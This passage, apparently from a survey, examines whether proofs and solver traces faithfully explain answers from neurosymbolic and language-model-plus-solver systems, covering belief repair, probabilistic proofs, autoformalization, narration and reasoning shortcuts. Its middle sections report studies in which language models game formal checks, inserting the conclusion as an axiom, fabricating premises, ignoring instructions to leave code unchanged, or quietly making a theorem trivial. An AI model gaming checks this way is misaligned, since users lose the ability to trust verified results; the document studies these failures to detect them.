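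A CaRing proof leaves out failed attempts. If the program also contained the rule "kind things are quiet", Prolog might first try and fail to prove that Erin is kind, and the finished proof wouldn't mention it. When the answer is "no", there is no proof to show, so someone who asks why needs to see the failed attempts. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses a Prolog meta-interpreter that also records whether each attempt succeeded or failed, and a language model uses the record to find and correct faulty rules.

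Other solvers reason by contradiction. To test whether Erin must be quiet, they add the assumption that she is not and look for a way to make all the statements true together. If there is none, the statements are unsatisfiable and Erin must be quiet. Ye and colleagues note that the solvers they considered can output a proof of this, for example as a resolution refutation, which combines statements until two of them conflict:

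```
1. Erin is cold.                        given
2. Erin is not cold, or she is rough.   from "cold things are rough"
3. Erin is not rough, or she is quiet.  from "rough things are quiet"
4. Erin is not quiet.                   assumed
5. Erin is not rough.                   from 3 and 4
6. Erin is not cold.                    from 2 and 5
7. Contradiction.                       from 1 and 6
```

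A separate program can check each line of a certificate of unsatisfiability, so nobody has to trust the solver. But the certificate doesn't record the solver's whole search, and for a problem with many cases it can be far too long to read. It is better for proving that the answer follows from the formulas than for helping a person understand why.

Checking is easier when the solver finds values that satisfy every condition, because anyone can put x = 2 and y = 1 into the two equations. Showing that no other values work requires a proof like the one above.

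### Settling conflicts between a model's beliefs

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, present REFLEX, a system that takes both its facts and its rules from a language model and uses a symbolic optimizer to resolve conflicts between them. They count a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true.

One question asks what happens when someone heats ice. The model rejected the correct option, that this leaves a puddle. But it accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two statements together imply the rejected one. REFLEX collects such statements and rules by repeatedly asking the model for reasons, then looks for the cheapest way to make them consistent:

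```
cost = total confidence of the beliefs it reverses
     + total confidence of the rules it breaks
```

In a made-up example, the model's confidence is 0.9 that heating ice melts it, 0.8 that melting results in a puddle, 0.95 that these two statements together imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, and 0.6 that heating ice does not leave a puddle. Reversing the last belief carries the smallest penalty, so REFLEX answers that heating ice leaves a puddle and shows the two supporting statements.

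Across three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96%, with little change in accuracy. Consistency is the share of rules with accepted premises whose conclusions the system also accepts. The optimizer can make an answer worse if the model assigns high confidence to a false statement. In one case, the system concluded that river deltas always provide fresh water because the model assigned high confidence to the statements that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water.

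Kassner and colleagues claim that the result faithfully explains the overall system's answer, but make no claim about the reasoning inside the language model. This limit is reasonable because the final answer comes from the revised beliefs, even when the model originally gave a different answer.

The supporting statements are still only part of the explanation. If the model's confidence that heating ice does not leave a puddle had been 0.85 instead of 0.6, the optimizer would have dropped the belief that melting results in a puddle, and the answer could have been different. A user who sees only the supporting statements can't tell how close the decision was. The collections of beliefs averaged more than 350 statements per question, so showing every statement wouldn't help most people.

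### When many proofs contribute to one answer

Some systems, such as DeepProbLog, combine proofs with probabilities. Neural networks supply the probabilities of the basic facts, and the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the situations in which the logic program can prove it. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that a single tree can represent all the proofs, using one kind of branch for conditions that must all hold and another for alternative rules, any of which would do.

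Suppose the program has no information about Erin's temperature, but its rules say that people in rooms 1, 4 and 7 are quiet. A network reads her room number from a blurred photograph and gives a probability of 0.30 for room 1, 0.25 for room 4, 0.20 for room 7 and 0.25 for all the others together. There are three possible proofs that Erin is quiet. Since she has only one room, at most one of them can apply, and their probabilities add up:

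```
P(Erin is quiet) = 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75
```

The system answers "yes" if the probability is above 0.5. If it shows only the most probable proof, the user reads that Erin is in room 1 and that people in room 1 are quiet. That proof is valid and the system used it, but it contributes only 0.30 of the 0.75 (40%) and would have led to "no" by itself.

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores show this. The probability falls by 0.45 when only the rule about room 1 is kept, so the displayed proof has poor sufficiency. Removing that rule lowers the probability by 0.30, which is the comprehensiveness score. A better explanation would be that Erin is probably in one of three rooms whose occupants are quiet.

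Proofs that can apply at the same time require a different calculation. Suppose Erin is cold with a probability of 0.5 and, independently, tall with a probability of 0.4, and either would prove that she is quiet. Adding the two probabilities would double-count the cases in which she is both. The correct probability that she is quiet is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70. Each proof's contribution depends on which others the system has already counted, so there is no single correct way to divide the 0.70 between the two proofs.

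Neural theorem provers typically score an answer by its best proof alone. They represent each symbol as a list of numbers and allow approximate matches, so a rule about "cold" can apply to "chilly" at a lower score. If the three proofs about Erin's room had scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the two approaches would compare as follows:

| | Adding up the proofs | Taking the best proof |
|---|---|---|
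| Score for "Erin is quiet" | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Answer with a threshold of 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Score with only the displayed proof | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score without the displayed proof | 0.45 | 0.25 |

When a system takes its score from the best proof alone, showing that proof accounts for the whole score, which makes a short explanation much easier to defend. However, the system cannot combine several weak pieces of evidence, the same limitation that kept MMDRUM from counting Alice's contacts.

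Limits on the search also affect the explanation. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that systems often stop looking for proofs at a fixed depth. A neural-symbolic system can score any fact, so its proof may rest on facts it has scored but not proved. Users need to know which facts in a proof are known and which are a network's estimates.

### When a network finds the proof and an engine checks it

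The hardest case to classify is a system in which a neural network suggests the steps of a proof and a symbolic engine checks whether they are correct. Geometry systems work this way because many geometry proofs need an extra point or line that isn't in the problem. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C, a network might suggest marking the midpoint M of BC. The engine can then establish that triangles ABM and ACM have three pairs of equal sides, so their corresponding angles are equal.

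*Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes OMNI-GEO, a system in which both the network and the engine can propose steps. The engine applies every theorem itself and records which earlier statements it used. If the network introduces an equation, the system marks it as open until the engine can derive it from something established. The system also blocks the network from inserting the answer directly. A finished proof is guaranteed only if it doesn't depend on any open statements, so a user has to check for them.

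Much of these systems' success depends on the network. Without the network's constructions and equations, OMNI-GEO's average accuracy on three sets of geometry problems fell from 90.8% to 71.5%. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, OMNI-GEO solved 21 without any special training of the network. AlphaGeometry, whose network learned from 100 million examples, solved 25, and TongGeometry, which drew on 6.7 billion generated problems, solved all 30. The systems probably differ largely in how well they choose what to try, and a finished proof doesn't explain that choice. For example, the proof would state that M is the midpoint of BC, but not why the network suggested that point.

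The same is true of proofs that language models write in Lean. Ni and colleagues describe two systems. TheoremLlama trains a language model to write Lean proofs directly, while Draft, Sketch, and Prove writes an informal proof first and uses it to guide a formal one. The informal proof may be closer to how the system found the result, but it is a language model's written reasoning, so it needs the same tests as any other chain of thought.

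People who consider a checked proof a faithful explanation can point out that the system would not have given the answer without the proof. If someone replaced a step with an invalid one, the checker would reject the proof. They can also argue that no proof records how it was found. A Datalog proof leaves out the rules that led nowhere, and mathematicians don't publish their failed attempts. Creswell and Shanahan want a trace to let users decide whether a conclusion is justified, and a checked proof does this very well.

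The argument against calling the proof a faithful explanation is that faithfulness concerns the computation that produced the answer, which in these systems includes the network's search. The network might have guessed the result from a similar problem in its training data and then looked for a proof. Someone who reads the proof as an account of how the system reached its answer would be wrong, and Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement of aligned faithfulness is meant to rule out such misunderstandings.

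A proof's faithfulness as an explanation depends largely on whether the system can answer without one. If a language model answers first and the system displays that answer even if it finds no proof, any proof it does find is a post-hoc explanation, however carefully the engine checks it. If the system withholds its answer until the engine accepts a proof, the proof faithfully explains why the system accepted the answer. It does not explain how the network found the proof, or why it tried to prove that statement and not another.

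For a mathematical theorem, knowing why the system accepted the result is usually enough. If the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove both a statement and its negation, so a biased search might fail to find a proof, but it can't lead the system to accept a false statement.

The network's choices matter more when the rules allow arguments on both sides, as with the selector that picked only the sentences about coldness. A checker doesn't correct one-sided choices. If an insurer's system searches only for grounds to refuse a claim, the checker can still accept its proof.

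## Errors in translating the question into logic and the proof back into words

A proof checker works only with the formulas it receives. If a language model mistranslates the question, the checker can accept every step of a proof about a different problem. Premise 3, that the formal problem means the same as the question, is then false. Premise 5, that the text shown to the user is the trace, can also fail when a language model turns the result back into words.

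### Valid proofs from wrong formulas

Suppose a text says that Erin is rough and tall, that cold things are rough, and that things that are both cold and tall are quiet. Is Erin quiet? Nothing shows that she is cold, so the answer should be "unknown". A good translation into Datalog would be:

```
rough(erin).
tall(erin).
rough(X) :- cold(X).
quiet(X) :- cold(X), tall(X).
```

Any one of these four mistakes would change the answer to "yes":

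| Mistake | Change to the code | Resulting proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed implication | The third line becomes `cold(X) :- rough(X).` | Erin is rough, so she is cold. She is cold and tall, so she is quiet. |
| Dropped condition | The fourth line becomes `quiet(X) :- tall(X).` | Erin is tall, so she is quiet. |
| Invented premise | Extra line: `cold(erin).` | Erin is cold and tall, so she is quiet. |
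| Conclusion entered as an axiom | Extra line: `quiet(erin).` | Erin is quiet, because the program states it. |

An axiom is a statement that a formal system accepts without proof. All four proofs are valid and faithful, so a user could find the mistake only by comparing the code with the original text.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into four groups. Mistranslations change part of a statement, for example by reversing an implication or writing "some" for "all". Fabrications add statements that aren't in the text, and omissions leave out a premise or a condition. Contradictions make the premises inconsistent, which is especially harmful because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

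Many translation errors only prevent a proof, so the user gets no answer. Kim and colleagues use the term "formalization gaming" for errors that make a proof possible when an accurate translation would not. The definition depends only on the outcome, not on what the model intended.

### Little sign of forced proofs in a single pass

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each model had to translate the premises into Lean, state the conclusion as a theorem, and prove either the theorem or its negation. If it could do neither, it could answer "uncertain". Such problems have no library of ready-made definitions, so each model chose its own symbols and axioms.

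In the first set of experiments, the model translated the question and wrote the proof in one pass, under three kinds of instruction. In the first, it could choose its answer freely. In the second, the researchers told it to prove "true" in one run and "false" in another. In the third, they did the same but also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. An accurate translation of consistent premises can't support both proofs, so if both succeeded, the model had changed the translation to suit the answer.

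Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the code. This includes code in which the model stated the axioms but abandoned the proof, so these figures don't measure how often it completed a proof.

When they could choose any answer, both models answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of problems, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. After Kim and colleagues set aside eight FOLIO problems with faulty premises or labels, no model under any instruction proved both answers for more than four problems.

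Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged the translations behind 124 wrong answers and found nothing wrong with 95 of them. This is puzzling because a valid proof from an accurate translation should give the right answer. Some of those problems may have had wrong labels, and the judge may have missed some errors. The hint about literal translation raised the share of bad translations from 16% to 35%, but those shares represent only 12 and 17 bad translations.

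### Separating translation from proof

In the second set of experiments, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. It then received this code again, with an instruction to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 often ignored the instruction. It added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and Kim and colleagues analyzed 105 of these cases:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
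| General knowledge that wasn't in the text | 17 |
| A made-up statement | 13 |
| A statement that made the axioms contradictory | 12 |
| Some other error | 2 |
| Nothing harmful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly when it was stuck. On 73 of the 88 problems where it did so, it added them in only some runs, and those runs took more attempts on average than the others (2.06 compared with 1.31).

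A program can catch these additions by comparing the code from the two stages. A developer could also prevent them by having the second stage output only the proof and inserting it into the original file.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors were already in the first translation, so comparing the stages would not reveal them. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion required a rule linking results in a place to results at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its chain of thought included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "true", which was correct, and the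 judge didn't detect the substitution.

GPT-5 translated the same premise accurately but couldn't prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", so adding an axiom didn't always lead to a definite answer.

Splitting the task also reduced accuracy, which was 59% to 76%, compared with about 70% to 87% when the models worked in one pass with a free choice of answer. The experiment's design may be partly responsible, because the second stage couldn't send a bad translation back for correction, so the model had to either give up or break the instruction.

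### Assumptions that the text leaves out

People fill gaps like the one in the Olympics problem without noticing. A translator has to decide which unstated assumptions to write down, and this is especially difficult with contracts.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied clauses from real confidentiality agreements. A system had to decide whether a statement followed from a clause, contradicted it, or did neither. When the researchers relabelled existing data by a strict logical standard, 71 examples moved from "follows" to "neither". For instance, one clause applied to all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Under the strict standard, this doesn't imply that the agreement covers spoken information, because the clause doesn't state that speech is a form of disclosure, though most lawyers would probably accept the inference.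 Even with the strict definitions, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

When language models judged the clauses directly, they often supplied missing assumptions. Using the annotators' guidelines, they wrongly answered "follows" instead of "neither" in 12% to 30% of all examples. When the models translated the clauses into logic and the solver Z3 gave the verdict, this error rate fell to between 1% and 13%.

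Wang and colleagues also asked each model to work through its own formulas as a solver would, and compared its verdicts with Z3's:

| Model | Accuracy, model's verdict | Accuracy, solver's verdict | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

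Wang and colleagues conclude that the models scored higher by using assumptions that weren't in the formulas, but this is only part of the explanation. Unusable code counted against the solver. Excluding it would raise the solver's accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B to about 64%, almost the same as the model's own. Claude's code always ran, but the paper's breakdown of its errors adds up to only 12%, which would put the solver ahead of the model. The strict labels also penalize any answer that needs an outside assumption. Where the models did better, they may have been filling gaps in their own translations, such as a missing line stating that "Recipient" and "Receiving Party" are the same.

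The individual verdicts are more worrying, because models often output that a statement followed from the formulas or contradicted them when Z3 found that it did neither. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding unusable code. A user who saw the formulas next to such a verdict would wrongly think the verdict came from them, so premise 1 fails as well.

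A solver doesn't protect against assumptions that the translator adds to the formulas. For example, one clause required a party to return "any and all materials" on request, but the translation added permissions and obligations that the clause doesn't mention. The solver Z3 would treat these additions like any other premise.

Some systems add assumptions on purpose. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGOS, which prompts a language model for missing common knowledge when the solver can't reach an answer. The paper illustrates this with the claim that an arctic fox's coat turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The model generates the rule that a white fox reflects the sun, then the rule that something that reflects the sun doesn't absorb it. After the model adds one more rule,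 the solver can show that the claim is false.

ARGOS accepts a suggested rule if the language model gives it high enough scores for common sense and relevance. The added rules appear in the formal problem, so a user can see and dispute them. Cotnareanu and colleagues tested whether these rules did any harm, using puzzles about family relationships for which they had the complete set of correct rules. The added rules did not change the logical answer to any of the puzzles. But family relationships follow definite rules, and common sense about contracts or medicine is much harder to check.

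ARGOS sometimes takes its answer from a vote rather than from the solver, even if it has collected a list of formal rules. In each round, it also has the language model answer the question five times with a chain of thought. If enough of the answers agree, the system stops and returns that answer, and the number required falls with each round.

Cotnareanu and colleagues also had a person evaluate ARGOS's reasoning and ordinary chains of thought on FOLIO for what they call faithfulness. The evaluator can judge whether the reasoning is correct by reading it, but would have to know whether the answer came from the solver or the vote to tell whether the reasoning produced it.

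### How newer models translate and judge translations

Most tests of formalization use correct statements as input. A translator that turns false statements into true ones would pass such tests, but it would be useless for finding mistakes in someone's reasoning. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) therefore took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and made a false version of each. They translated both versions into Lean and had an automatic prover try to prove or refute each translation.

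If a correct step becomes a false formula, or an incorrect step becomes a true one, the translation must have changed the meaning. Cornish and colleagues call the second failure silent correction. In one example, they altered a number to make a claim about a real number x false. The translator, Kimina, changed x to a natural number. No natural number satisfies the premise 3^x = 5, so the premises could never all be true and the altered claim followed automatically.

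They combined the failures they could detect into one score:

```
score = 1/2 × (share of correct steps that became refutable)
      + 1/2 × (share of false steps that became provable)
      + share of all steps with no usable translation
```

The score is a minimum estimate of how often a translator fails, because a weak prover would miss some failures but wouldn't normally report false ones. A translator could still get a perfect score without translating faithfully, by turning every correct step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1".

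The four models trained specifically for this task all silently corrected many false steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did this most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training models to produce statements that Lean can prove. The frontier models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made such corrections much less often, as did Qwen Plus.

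Another benchmark tests whether models can find errors in existing translations. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had experts compare 460 mathematical statements with Lean versions and mark which phrases corresponded and which did not. The best of eight models was GPT-6 Astra. It was good at telling whether a translation contained an error, with an accuracy of 93.1% averaged over good and bad translations. But it was much worse at finding all the errors:

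| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 score for locating errors and labelling them correctly | 47.8% |
| Faulty translations in which it found every error | 34.3% |
| The same, for translations with two or more errors | 4.5% |
| Ambiguous cases that it recognized as ambiguous | 28.2% |

In the last test, Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text that settled what a statement meant. Astra usually picked one reading and gave a definite verdict. When the text made clear which reading applied, Astra judged both readings correctly in 96.9% of cases, so a lack of mathematical ability wasn't the cause.

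These results suggest that a frontier model is useful for rejecting bad translations but unreliable for repairing them. A developer who fixed the one error Astra reported might miss another.

### Translating back and testing equivalence

One way to check a translation is to turn the formula back into English and compare it with the original. This comparison is hard to automate reliably because no program can decide for certain whether two English sentences mean the same thing. For many kinds of formulas, though, a solver can decide whether two are equivalent by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other is false. If no such situation exists, they are equivalent. For example, the formulas for "cold things are rough" and "things that aren't rough aren't cold" are equivalent even though they look different.

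Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, combine the two ideas. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English without seeing the original, and then translates that English back into logic. A solver compares the two formulas. The formulas must use the same symbols to be comparable, so Amrollahi and colleagues prepared a fixed vocabulary for each area of law.

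They tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules. When they didn't match, a language model identified the step that had gone wrong and the system redid it, up to three times. This raised the share of matches to between 79% and 95%. The highest figures came from using Claude to find the faults in GPT-5.2's translations. When GPT-5.2 checked its own work, it nearly always identified the first translation as the faulty step.

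The method can't detect an error that survives the whole round trip. In the puzzle about Erin, the process might go like this:

```
Original:            Things that are both cold and tall are quiet.
First translation:   quiet(X) :- tall(X).
Back into English:   Tall things are quiet.
Second translation:  quiet(X) :- tall(X).
```

The formulas match, but both leave out the same condition. Comparing the two English sentences would reveal the mistake. Amrollahi and colleagues made that comparison with a small language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. The model flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched and 29% of those whose formulas did not. A match is therefore some evidence of a good translation, though the model makes mistakes too, especially on legal text.

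The system stops making repairs as soon as the two formulas agree, so a higher rate of agreement doesn't prove that the translations have become more accurate. The rules that still failed often contained exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on another quantity, all of which are common in law.

### Sampling several translations

A developer can also generate several translations and check whether they agree. When Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments, one model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about at least one person in one run and about everybody in another. When translation and proof were separate, the models gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61% to 72% of problems. Such disagreement is a useful warning, and a system could respond by asking the user what the sentence means.

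Agreement between repeated translations is weak evidence that they are correct, because a model may misread a sentence the same way every time. Using different models helps if they make different mistakes. Comparing only the final answers can miss differences between translations, since two of them may lead to "yes" for different reasons. Testing whether the formulas are equivalent is stricter, but it requires the formulas to share a vocabulary.

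### Having people check the formulas

A person, unlike a solver, can compare the formulas with what they meant to ask, but they need to understand the formal language and can still miss errors. Feng and colleagues describe a theorem about vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers. Its Lean version in an expert-curated collection covered only the complex numbers, and other experts later judged it wrong. For Texas law, the vocabulary alone contains close to 200 symbols, and Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to check every rule by hand.

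Wang and colleagues propose asking lawyers narrower questions. When the solver can't settle a legal question, it would search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. In the puzzle about Erin, the only question for a person would be whether she is cold. This would make good use of a person's time, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong premise already in the formulas.

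### Turning the verdict into an answer

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the work of a language model with a solver into formalizing the question, deciding the formal problem and narrating the result. A proof or certificate covers only the middle part:

```
question → [formalizing] → formula → [deciding] → verdict → [narrating] → answer
```

The solver's verdict may not look like an answer to the user's question. For example, when a solver reasons by contradiction, "unsatisfiable" means "yes, Erin must be quiet". A language model must account for this to report the result correctly.

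A language model that narrates the result can contradict a verdict that a checker has verified. In Huang and Deng's experiments with five small open models, this happened under neutral conditions in only 4 of 240 cases, all with Llama-3.1-8B.

For a yes-or-no question, the remedy is simple. A short program computes the conclusion from the verdict:

```
unsatisfiable → "Yes, it follows that Erin is quiet."
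satisfiable   → "No, it does not follow that Erin is quiet."
```

Huang and Deng prove that a system can catch every reversed conclusion only if it can compute the right conclusion from the verdict. Such a system may as well print that conclusion instead of checking the language model's version. The user then gets the right conclusion whatever the language model writes, if the formalization and the verdict are correct.

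This protects only the conclusion. If a language model also explains the reasons, it can leave out a premise or add a step that the engine never took. Suppose the engine proves that Erin is quiet because she is cold and tall, and the model writes that she is quiet because she is cold. The explanation is wrong because it omits that she is tall, even though the conclusion is correct.

### Writing the explanation from the trace

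A program can make the explanation match the proof as well by filling fixed templates with the recorded steps. In *Moxia*, Bruno (2026) presents a system that does this for mathematics problems. When the system uses a language model, the model rewrites the problem in a narrow format. Ordinary code then computes the answer and records each step, and a separate program turns the record into sentences. That program contains no language model and has no access to the original problem, so it has no other information to add to the steps.

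In one example, the task is to count the ways seven people can sit around a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit next to each other. The language model outputs only the number of people (n = 7) and the number to keep apart (k = 3). The code counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the other four people, which leaves four gaps between them. It then counts 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to place the three people in different gaps, so the answer is 6 × 24 = 144. The explanation gives these steps because the code carried them out.

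The guarantee doesn't cover the first step, in which the language model extracts values from the problem. If the model wrote k = 2 by mistake, the code would seat five people in 4! = 24 ways, place the other two in 5 × 4 = 20 ways and return 480. The explanation would describe that calculation accurately but answer a different question. A user can spot such a mistake if the system displays the extracted values, as Moxia's public demonstration does.

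Moxia answered 95.6% of 5,000 problems from a mathematics benchmark correctly and declined to answer the rest. Bruno designed the system using problems from the same test set, so this score doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. All but ten of the correct answers came with a derivation, and many also came with a Lean theorem produced by the system. An early check found that two of these theorems were false, though the corresponding answers were correct.

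Templates make explanations harder to read because they repeat the same phrases, can't adjust to what a reader already knows, and give routine steps as much space as important ones. A two-step proof about Erin would still be easy to follow, but a long proof might run to pages of nearly identical sentences. Other explanations are too short. When Moxia's code applies a formula in one step, the explanation is one line, because Bruno prefers "a thin true explanation to a rich invented one". A student might want to know why the formula works, but the trace doesn't include the reason.

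Templates also take a lot of work and limit what a system can handle. Moxia has 5,741 routes for different kinds of problem, and it declines questions that fit none of them. A developer could have a language model write a summary that is easier to follow and display it beside the template text, but readers would have to check the summary against that text before relying on it.

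## Correct proofs over symbols that do not mean what their names say

Systems such as DeepProbLog apply fixed rules to symbols that a neural network recognizes in images. In these systems, premise 4 (the symbols mean what their names say) can fail even if the rules are correct and the engine applies them perfectly. Labelling every object in every image is expensive, so developers usually train these systems only on the final answers. The network can then use the symbols in any way that leads to the right answers.

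### Swapping 0 and 1

Suppose two images each show a handwritten 0 or 1, and the label is "different" or "same". One network reads each image separately and outputs the symbol 0 or 1. A fixed rule then compares the two symbols. The network can map digits to symbols in four ways:

| An image of 0 becomes | An image of 1 becomes | Right answers on the four possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
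| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two maps get every label right, but only the first is the intended one. With the second map, a system given a 0 and a 1 would correctly answer "different", but its proof would use the false premises that the first digit is 1 and the second is 0. More training data wouldn't help, because all four pairs fit both maps.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions:

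```
L(p) = max over p' of L(p')     and     p(C | x) ≠ p*(G | x) for some input x
```

L(p) is the average log-probability that the system gives to the correct training labels. p(C | x) is the network's probabilities for the symbols, and p*(G | x) describes the concepts actually present in the input. A reasoning shortcut fits the training labels as well as any version of the system could, but gives at least some symbols the wrong meaning.

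The same thing can happen to the self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still outputs "stop" whenever it should, but when the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation given is that the light is red.

This does no harm if people only want correct answers to the same kind of question. It causes problems when they read the explanation or reuse the symbols. Marconato and colleagues imagine an autonomous ambulance that uses the same network but has an extra rule allowing it to ignore red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, it would then drive on when a pedestrian was in the way. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have a similar problem, because it would be about whatever the symbol "pedestrian" had come to mean.

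### How many shortcuts a task allows

Under two assumptions, researchers can count the maps that fit. The input must settle which concepts are present, and the concepts must settle the label. Marconato and colleagues then count every map α from true concepts to symbols that meets this condition:

```
β(α(g)) = β(g)   for every combination of concepts g in the training data
```

Here β stands for the rules, which turn a combination of concepts into a label. The intended map always meets the condition, so any other map that meets it is a shortcut. The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, which combinations appear in the data, what else the training rewards, and which maps the network's design allows.

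Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, work out the count for a network that can map each combination of concepts however it likes, when the data include every combination:

```
number of maps that fit = product over all labels y of  (n_y)^(n_y)
```

n_y is the number of combinations that lead to label y. In the two-image task, "same" and "different" each come from two combinations, so a network that reads both images at once has 2² × 2² = 16 maps that fit. With three images and a label for whether the number of 1s is odd, the count is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. The intended map is the only one that fits if every label comes from exactly one combination, which is rare in practice.

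Extra training signals reduce the number. These are the counts for the two-image task:

| What the training uses | One network reads both images at once | One network reads each image separately |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 16 | 2 |
| Labels, and rebuilding the images from the symbols | 4 | 2 |
| Labels, and a second task: "Are both digits 1?" | 4 | 1 |
| Labels, and the correct symbols for the pair (0, 1) | 8 | 1 |

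Rebuilding the images, or reconstruction, forces the network to use different symbols for different digits, but it can't rule out a swap, because the swapped symbols contain just as much information. The second task rules out a swap if the network reads each image separately. A network that had swapped the symbols would read two 1s as two 0s and wrongly answer "no".

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses a search to check whether the rules allow exactly one valid map. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the label is the difference between two numbers modulo 4, adding 1 to every symbol (with 3 becoming 0) changes no answers. By searching for a second valid map, a developer could identify a task that allows shortcuts before training a network on it.

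### High label accuracy, low concept accuracy

These counts show which shortcuts are possible, but not whether networks learn them. Marconato and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The last of these measures how well an output satisfies the rules, using a logic where statements can be partly true. They trained each system until they had 30 versions that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On the three-bit odd-or-even task, every version had learned a shortcut. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of versions had, depending on the system, even though the training data included every pair of digits.

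Making the systems handle each digit or bit separately reduced the share to zero on both tasks. A network that reads every image in the same way has to read a 3 as 3, because two 3s must add up to 6. In the odd-or-even task, it can't swap 0 and 1, because swapping them in all three positions would turn an odd number of 1s into an even number.

That protection disappears when some combinations are missing from the data. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the example of a training set with only 0 + 6 = 6 and 2 + 8 = 10. A network could read the first pair as 3 and 3, and the second as 5 and 5. To study this, Marconato and colleagues trained the systems on 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. They also tested a task with only three pairs, and real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The table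 gives F1 scores out of 100 for the final labels and for the concepts:

| Task | System | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, 16 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Adding, 16 pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Adding, 16 pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Adding, three pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Adding and multiplying, three pairs | Semantic Loss | 100.0 | 99.8 |
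| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with concept labels | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

On the 16 pairs, the systems read almost no digits correctly. Random guessing would score about 10, so the networks must have misread the digits systematically, and their proofs would have correctly added the wrong numbers.

The driving result is harder to interpret. A label score of 71.4 is far from perfect, so the system doesn't strictly meet the definition of a reasoning shortcut, and some of its concept errors may be ordinary mistakes. A network trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3 on concepts, so it is better to compare the system's 39.4 with about 60 than with 100. For some actions, though, the system gave every scene the same set of symbols, as we would expect from a shortcut.

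### What the remedies achieved

All three systems scored above 98 on concepts when they were trained to predict both the sum and the product of digits. But this kind of training requires a second task that uses the same concepts and breaks the symmetry, and a developer may not have one.

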